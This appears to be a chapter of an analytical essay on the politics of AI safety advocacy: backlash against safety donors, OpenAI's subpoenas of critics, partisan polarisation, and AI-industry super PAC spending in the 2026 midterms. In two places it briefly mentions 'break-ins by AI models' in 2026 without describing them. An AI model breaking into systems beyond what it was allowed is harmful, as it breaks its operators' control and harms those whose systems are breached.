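In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes shows how well-organised groups that lose from a law can undermine it after it passes. She follows clean-energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio, most of which required utilities to get a rising share of their electricity from renewable sources. Stokes uses the term "fog of enactment" for the difficulty that even well-informed groups often have in predicting a law's effects at the time it passes. Some future opponents therefore let it through.

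Ohio's legislators passed a clean energy law almost unanimously in 2008. Once its costs to utilities became clear, the companies and their allies fought it by lobbying legislators and regulators, and through party politics, public campaigns and the courts. The state froze the law's targets in 2014. A 2019 law cut them and made customers subsidise two nuclear plants. Federal prosecutors later showed that the utility FirstEnergy had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, and a jury convicted him in 2023. In Arizona, the largest utility secretly paid for advertising in a 2014 election for the commission that regulates it.

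Germany's new wind and solar firms grew quickly enough to defend the law that had created them. In Stokes's four states, the utilities stayed richer and better connected than the new wind and solar firms. However, Stokes chose states with serious fights over these laws, so we cannot tell from her cases how often such laws erode. California and New York raised their renewable energy targets in the same period. Kansas made its standard voluntary in 2015, but wind already supplied more than a fifth of the state's electricity by then, so the loss was partly symbolic.

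Ohio's experience makes the unanimous House vote for Illinois's audit law less reassuring. The law's effects will begin to become clearer in 2028, when companies receive their first audit reports and learn what the duty costs them. Safety groups should expect a serious attempt to weaken the law then.

### How environmental protection became partisan

The Clean Air Act of 1970 passed the Senate 73 to 0, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it. Congress passed a stronger version in 1990, by 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, again with a Republican president's support. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on their environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat's score and the average Republican's was roughly 20 points in the early 1970s and has been above 80 in recent years.

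Western ranchers and mining interests resisted federal land rules in the late 1970s, and Ronald Reagan then put people sympathetic to them in charge of the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency. Conservative think tanks later disputed the science on environmental problems. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman (2008) examined 141 English-language books that doubted the seriousness of these problems and linked more than 92 percent of them to conservative think tanks. Voters split along party lines later than politicians did. Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Dunlap (2014) found that the gap between Republican and Democratic voters' support for environmental spending grew mainly after 1992.

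Environmental advocates also contributed to the backlash. Environmental groups endorsed mostly Democrats, and Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, became the public face of climate change. In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of news coverage and found that Republican voters' doubts about climate change tended to follow messages from Democratic politicians more than those from their own leaders. Some advocates also made predictions that failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and critics of environmentalism still quote him.

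Opponents are probably mostly responsible for the backlash. The industries that paid for pollution control already leaned Republican, and environmental groups endorsed Democrats partly because Republicans had begun to vote against them. But advocates could have chosen more Republican messengers and more cautious forecasts without anyone's permission.

### Fellows in Congress

AI safety groups had been prominent in Washington for only a few months when reporters began to examine who funded them. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon fellowship. Each of the three senators leading AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.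 Senator Blumenthal, who had just published a plan to license AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy also had personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in the company. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2017 history of field-building for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

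Critics inferred that the network would protect the leading companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that few firms could cope with a licensing regime and that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias and misinformation. Politico's evidence covers funding and employment, so it cannot show that a fellow changed a bill. The critics' inference also fits poorly with the fact that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. Open Philanthropy replied that rules on frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

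The groups' replies were weaker on openness. Horizon's director said the fellowship did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, but did not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but expected no particular worldview. A researcher at RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, circulated a licensing proposal and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said the document was unfinished. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where such fellows came from, which Horizon could easily have provided.

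### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a billion-dollar campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who maps the organisations that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few donors from effective altruism, above all Moskovitz, and called the result a top-down movement.

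Few people in AI safety would dispute that a small number of donors fund most of the field, but the argument fails when it attributes public doubts about AI to those donors. Sacks pointed out that 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. In the same survey, reported in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the figure was 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands. Both countries were about as doubtful as the United States, although the donors had concentrated on Washington. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022, while safety spending was growing.

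Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. Open Philanthropy said that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks and that it supported nonpartisan work.

Estimates of the money vary with what people count. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the Bull Moose Project, a group aligned with Trump, put effective altruist spending at $5.9 billion over six years. That total included left-of-centre political causes and general grantmaking, so it does not measure spending on AI safety.

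### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's door at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, the youth-led group that had supported California's SB 53. According to his account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, the company asked for all his private communications about the bill. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, received a similar demand. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes a man arriving with the papers at the home of the watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston.

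OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to change its corporate structure. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors had ties to its critics, according to The Decoder. He said it was standard procedure for a deputy to deliver the subpoenas, and he denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only asked for consistency with other standards. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) also reports that Kwon played the subpoenas down as routine.

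OpenAI suspected that Musk was involved with Encode, but Calvin denied it and OpenAI published nothing that showed otherwise. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. This is also an inference, but OpenAI's demand for messages about a state bill supports it, because the bill had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great." Whatever OpenAI's motive, a subpoena is a far greater burden on a one-person organisation than on OpenAI.

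### Humans First

About 75 people met in a Manhattan church in March 2026 to hear speakers from Humans First, a new group that then presented itself as nonpartisan. The organisers included Trump supporters and a former organiser for the left-wing Sunrise Movement. During the meeting, Sacks shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel and called the group "a censorship power play". More than 21 million people viewed the post, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

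*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel's piece in The Dossier, begins with checkable facts. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated Humans First and had not advertised the connection. The center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's philanthropy. An organiser then confirmed to NBC News that the center had incubated the group and lent it money to start.

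Schachtel concluded that Humans First was a front for political censorship. His essay cites no proposal by the group to restrict speech, and he conceded that the doubts of its best-known conservative supporters, such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, could be genuine. Joe Allen, a Bannon associate who worked with the group, said nobody had recruited him as a stooge. The Center for AI Safety responded that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better."

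A month after the meeting, Humans First rebranded as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally of 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that Humans First had taken none of his money. The newspaper also wrote that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy, but "its" could refer to either the center or Humans First, and the article does not document a grant to Humans First.

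The accusations continued after the rebrand. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, alleged that the group was using a left-wing network to organise protests against data centres. Some protesters had their own reasons for coming. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* quotes a New Jersey resident who helped to organise a protest after seeing a Facebook advertisement. She cared about a local data centre and had not known who Kremer was.

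### Does the devil shift explain it?

People in a devil shift overrate their opponents' power and malice, and Sacks's claim about power doesn't fit the record. If safety donors could create national opinion, they should have been able to save SB 1047, President Biden's executive order or the Center for AI Policy, and they lost all three. Some safety advocates think the industry controls government, but the Illinois law and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium are evidence against that. Their fear is better founded than Sacks's, though, because the industry's allies in the White House have legal authority, the most important resource a coalition can have. Trump issued his order against state AI laws five months after the Senate vote.

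Critics who allege malice often point to people's previous jobs. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) predicts that safety experts will become censors, partly because some once worked against disinformation. Yet the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois deal with catastrophic risks and incident reports and do not regulate political speech. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, presents the call for a slowdown as a premeditated effort by effective altruists. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. Both describe the same ties between donors, companies and nonprofits, so the ties alone cannot show which of them is right about motive.

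Safety advocates draw similar conclusions about their critics. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups.

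Johnston found the accounts by searching for people who pushed this message, so his data identify them but cannot measure their share of the public criticism. Some of the accounts had no known industry ties. A post that reached 173 million views could also provoke many people without any coordination. Johnston, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

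Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), published by Johnston's group, provides better evidence of organisation. It identifies more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". One of them labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. For most of the others, the report infers payment from patterns in their posts.

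A safety group that overestimates malice and assumes every critic is paid by someone will not listen to Raji, whose complaint about present harms had nothing to do with industry money. It may also give up on Republicans who could support testing.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Before ChatGPT, state legislators of both parties held similar views on some questions about AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, which 129 legislative offices in 44 states answered.

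| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Risks of personalised recommendations outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

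Only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey answered it, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With so few respondents, a gap between the parties smaller than about 18 points could easily be due to chance. The top three rows are therefore compatible with agreement, while the bottom three show real division over who should act and over police and military uses.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws. In 2019, Idaho's Republican legislature voted unanimously to let the public inspect the software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The sponsor won over doubters by dropping a requirement that the software be free of bias and keeping only the transparency requirement. The bail industry, whose business such software threatens, helped draft the bill. In Illinois, a 2019 law on AI in job interviews passed with support from both parties,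 but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made employers report applicants' race.

Colorado offers the closest comparison. In 2021 twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for a bill on AI in insurance pricing, insurers and chambers of commerce testified against it, and legislators split along party lines. No academics took part. A year later, six academics supported a stricter bill on facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and Republicans divided. The bills covered different subjects, so the academics may not be the reason Republicans divided. All four laws in the study passed, so it cannot show how often partisanship stops a bill from passing.

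Republican and Democratic voters still held similar views on AI after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center reported in November 2025 that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In a Future of Life Institute poll reported by Fortune (2026), 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the wording of its questions may have raised that figure. Local candidates from both parties have also won votes by campaigning against AI or for limits on its growth, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

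National politicians are moving apart faster. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Effective altruism is an easy target for Republicans because about 70 percent of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The attacks had not visibly reduced public worry, and a Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But Coxon's resignation and the break-ins by AI models happened around the same time, and these larger events may have hidden an effect of the attacks. On the environment, voters took a decade or more to follow their politicians, so agreement among voters in 2026 is weak evidence that they will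 agree in 2036.

### What advocates can control

Safety groups cannot stop Sacks from posting, but they can leave him less to reveal by disclosing their backers themselves. Michael Pfau and colleagues (2007) tested campaigns in which a company hid behind a group with a misleading name. The campaigns improved opinion of the company's cause at first, but damaged it once the researchers exposed the sponsor. The experiment concerned corporations, but Humans First's founders took a similar risk by not naming the Center for AI Safety on the group's first web page. Naming it there would have left Schachtel with much less to uncover.

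Disclosure does not prevent criticism. Politico used Horizon's own website to find where its fellows worked. But the article's most damaging details were those people had tried to keep private, such as the RAND email. AI safety groups still keep some of their funding private. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency from AI companies, passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs.

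More donors would make groups less dependent on any one of them, but nobody has shown that this reduces attacks. Weiss-Blatt's list includes the founders of Facebook, Skype, Ethereum and FTX. They made their money separately, but critics still treat them as one network because of their links to effective altruism. Money from small donors, or from foundations with no connection to the movement, would be harder to describe as part of that network.

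Opponents can quote a failed forecast for decades. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornado warnings and found that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by between 12 and 29 percent, presumably because residents had learned to ignore the sirens. Vague warnings are also a poor choice, because critics can fairly ask what would prove them wrong. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found across five experiments that giving a numerical range instead of a single figure reduced trust only slightly. An advocate who says there is a 10 to 30 percent chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 therefore loses little credibility now and keeps more of it if no such accident has happened by then.

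Recruiting sponsors from both parties is the strategy with the best evidence behind it. Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman found in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023) that members of Congress who attract more cosponsors from the other party get more of their bills through, whether or not their own party has the majority. Popular bills attract cosponsors anyway, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks. Sponsors also want something in return. The legislators' survey suggests that Republicans would ask for weaker enforcement, but Representative Maloy backed the strict SAFE Act outline because it left Utah free to write its own rules. Safety groups looking for more Republican sponsors could start with legislators who share her concern for state authority.

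## Election money in 2026

A legislator considering whether to sponsor an AI safety bill also has to consider the next election. In 2026 AI investors, executives and companies put tens of millions of dollars into congressional races, some to discourage such bills and some to encourage them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that money rarely decided lobbying disputes, but that finding predates super PACs. The 2026 midterms were the first large test of super PAC money in AI policy.

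### The crypto industry's example

The AI donors borrowed their method from the cryptocurrency industry, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February. The crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, raised a huge sum before the 2024 elections. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), it then punished candidates who opposed the rules the industry wanted and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

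Crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million on 67 congressional seats in 2024, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). They spent the most, $40.1 million, on the Ohio Senate race, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat and Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, took credit. Spending of about $10 million each helped two other Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win their Senate races. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) credits the strategy with a federal law on stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. But President Trump, who disclosed $1.4 billion in crypto profits, wanted crypto-friendly rules anyway, so the industry might have won that law for much less.

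It then failed to get the law it wanted most. White (2026), in *Issue 110*, reports that the Clarity Act, which would have written light regulation of crypto markets into law, fell far short of the 60 Senate votes it needed in autumn 2026. No Democrat voted to advance it. Kirsten Gillibrand, a longtime supporter of crypto, voted no a day after urging colleagues to back the bill. Trump's profits had become a scandal by then, and Democrats wanted limits on them. Election money may therefore work best on subjects most voters ignore, and AI is no longer one of them.

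### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. It spends through two super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

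Public First appeared a few months later under two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It also has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, does not disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving it $20 million. Anthropic's total had reached $40 million by August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave another $1 million.

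The networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Leading the Future told CNBC that it supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor had weakened. Public First defends state laws, but Carson called preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress first passed comprehensive rules. They mainly disagree over how much Congress should demand of AI companies before it overrides the states.

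### Reconciling the totals

News reports put the AI industry's election spending at between $29 million and $79 million. These figures can all be roughly right because they have different dates, include different groups and don't all count primaries. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives the lowest figure, which leaves out groups sceptical of the industry. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026) cites another from the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets.

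| Date of the count | Source | Spent | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | CNBC | $44 million | The two main networks, 40 candidates |
| Mid-July | WYSU | $43.3 million | AI super PACs in congressional races |
| August | Jenkins | $55.5 million | AI super PACs in federal races |
| Late October | Rouhandeh | $29 million | Pro-industry groups only |
| Late October | Sledge | $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only |
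| 3 November | White | $79 million | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats |

The last figure is the best one for the whole cycle. Of the $79 million, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The total leaves out state races. Meta has put at least $65 million into separate super PACs for those races, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

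Sums raised are harder to compare. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million, but in July WYSU reported a little over $75 million for Leading the Future. The larger figure probably includes affiliated groups that don't report to the Federal Election Commission, and perhaps pledges. Public First Action announced $80 million by the end of June. Adding up committee receipts can also count money twice. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* that donations, committee receipts and spending show the same money at different stages. For example, when Leading the Future passed $10 million to each of its two arms, that $20 million appeared twice in the network's receipts.

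### Manhattan and South Carolina

About a third of the $79 million went to the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, a Manhattan seat so Democratic that the primary in effect chose its next representative. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act and pushed for a tougher version than the one that became law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Three other AI-focused super PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting him, including around $13 million from Public First's Democratic arm, but he finished second.

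The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, notes that Lasher was the favourite anyway. Leading the Future's target therefore lost to another supporter of the same law, and Public First's side spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future on a choice between the two.

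Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks helped Bores, who had polled in single digits before they began, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. That is possible, but the $19 million of friendly advertising could explain his rise equally well, and Calvin's group campaigns for the kind of law Bores wrote.

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive November race. Two super PACs spent $4.8 million over the cycle on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives $4.1 million for the race, probably because the two counts include different groups.

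The table adds other races that Sataua and White describe. A dash means that neither lists money from that side.

| Race | Pro-industry money | Pro-safety money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida 25 | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina 1 | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Montana 1 | $590,000 for Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
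| Colorado 8 | – | $600,000 against Evans (R), $977,000 for Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2 | – | $960,000 for Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

A swing to the Democrats is a simple explanation for most of the results in the table. Democrats won control of Congress, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. They took Senate seats in Ohio, Texas, Iowa and Kansas, so a Republican with AI money lost in the same conditions as many Republicans without it. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, but Republicans it backed lost in Florida and Alabama. Anger about data centres may have contributed to the swing, but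 we can't tell how much from Graham's defeat alone.

Leading the Future also made only a limited effort in November. According to WIRED, as summarised by Stan, the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The midterms therefore provide little evidence of what $100 million would do if donors concentrated it on the closest contests.

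### Why win rates mislead

By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries and two had not yet faced voters. Every candidate Public First backed had won except Bores. Both networks mostly supported incumbents, and incumbents usually win.

Fairshake's 2026 record shows how much a win rate can flatter a super PAC. Its spokesman told a newsletter that its success rate was about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If its money had had no effect and each competitive race had been a coin toss, it would still have expected to win 83 of the 92 races (74 + 9), or 90 percent. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

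White's headline figure is also easy to misread. By the morning after the election, crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, and had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. But $64 million of the losing money went to crypto's attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Excluding that race, the PACs spent more on winning sides than on losing ones.

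A fair test would start with races that were close before the money arrived. White does this for general elections in *Election results*, using outside ratings of each seat. The test would then compare races that received money with similar races that didn't, since a national swing would affect both. If advertising raised a candidate's chances of winning from 50 to 60 percent, researchers counting wins would still need about 190 competitive races to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and crypto and AI super PACs together spent in 44.

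Researchers would learn more from changes in vote share than from wins, because losing by two points instead of six is still evidence that the spending had an effect. The best design would be for a super PAC to list 40 close races and randomly choose 20 to enter. Donors trying to win a majority are unlikely to agree to that, but a researcher could approximate it by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where the advertisements aired in only one of the markets.

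### What legislators fear

A super PAC can influence Congress without changing who sits in it. Molly White told WYSU that one junior representative would have little effect on AI law, and that the networks spent so much on Bores to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, similarly told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted politicians to expect an attack if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

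The few visible cases suggest that the threat has weakened. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, faced White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked the super PACs during his campaign and won a seat in the state senate. Andrews gave Graham a nickname based on his donors. On the night he won, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

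However, when a threat succeeds, the legislator never introduces the bill, so there is nothing to observe. The stricter federal drafts that followed the election came from members who had already chosen to work on AI. A more informative test would be whether members from competitive districts sponsor frontier AI bills in 2027 at the same rate as members from safe ones.

Brown's two races also show that one defeat is weak evidence of what election money can do. Legislators learned to fear crypto money partly because he lost in 2024, a good year for Republicans. He won in 2026, a good year for Democrats, although the industry spent even more against him. The money may have mattered little both times. But politicians' fear depends on what they believe the money can do, so his return probably makes them less afraid of Fairshake, whatever effect its advertisements had.

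### What voters noticed

Most of the AI super PACs' advertisements did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Any attention the networks drew to AI came mainly from news coverage and their opponents.

Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic messages about technology companies in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, and cites estimates of $60 million in spending on them. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against the big technology companies, and its count includes attacks on tax breaks and billionaire donors as well as AI. Still, campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so presumably many expected this one to work.

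On 3 November, voters in ten states decided directly on 41 local measures about data centres. They chose restrictions or bans in all but one of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and three other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five more banned data centres outright. In Texas, James Talarico, who won the Senate race, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

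These votes are better evidence of opinion than the candidates' results, because party loyalty plays a smaller part. But organisers tend to propose such measures where residents are already angry, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. Voters were also mostly worried about water, electricity and noise, and keeping a data centre out of one town doesn't limit what anyone may train elsewhere. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's polling, reported in June, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's. That was before the summer's break-ins by AI models, and nobody yet knows how much those changed the ranking.

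### Taking an AI company's money

Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments wrote AI policy. It also said, correctly, that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to stronger rules. Without Anthropic and its staff, candidates like Bores would have had far less help against Leading the Future, and a legislator deciding whether to write a tough bill might reasonably have expected no help.

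The most obvious drawback is lost credibility. White says the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", and much of the press covered the Manhattan race in those terms. Lasher dismissed both companies in one sentence. A voter who hears that one AI company is paying to regulate another has good reason to suspect a commercial motive, even if the proposed law would bind both. The money may also provoke the other side. Kovacevich believes that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws, although the group's donors had their own reasons to want lighter rules.

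A company's aims can also diverge from those of the groups it funds. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden some of the state laws that Public First defends. If such a bill came to a vote, Public First would have to decide whether to campaign against its best-known donor's proposal. The first $20 million from Anthropic was a quarter of what Public First Action had raised by the end of June, so losing the company's support would hurt.

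Anthropic tried to limit the problem by barring the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, but the condition may achieve less than it appears to. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on public education, Anthropic's gift could pay for that work and free the $20 million for campaigns without breaking the condition. If the nonprofit had planned no educational work, the gift would free nothing. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action moved nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter, which included the Bores primary. Other donors could easily have supplied all of it, but outsiders can't check because the nonprofit keeps its donors' names private.

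Public First Action could reduce the suspicion by publishing its donors and its education budget from before and after Anthropic's gift. Safety groups that want to avoid company money could study a smaller model, Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina. Its backers include union members, AI safety researchers, and current and former employees of OpenAI, whose president helps fund the other side.
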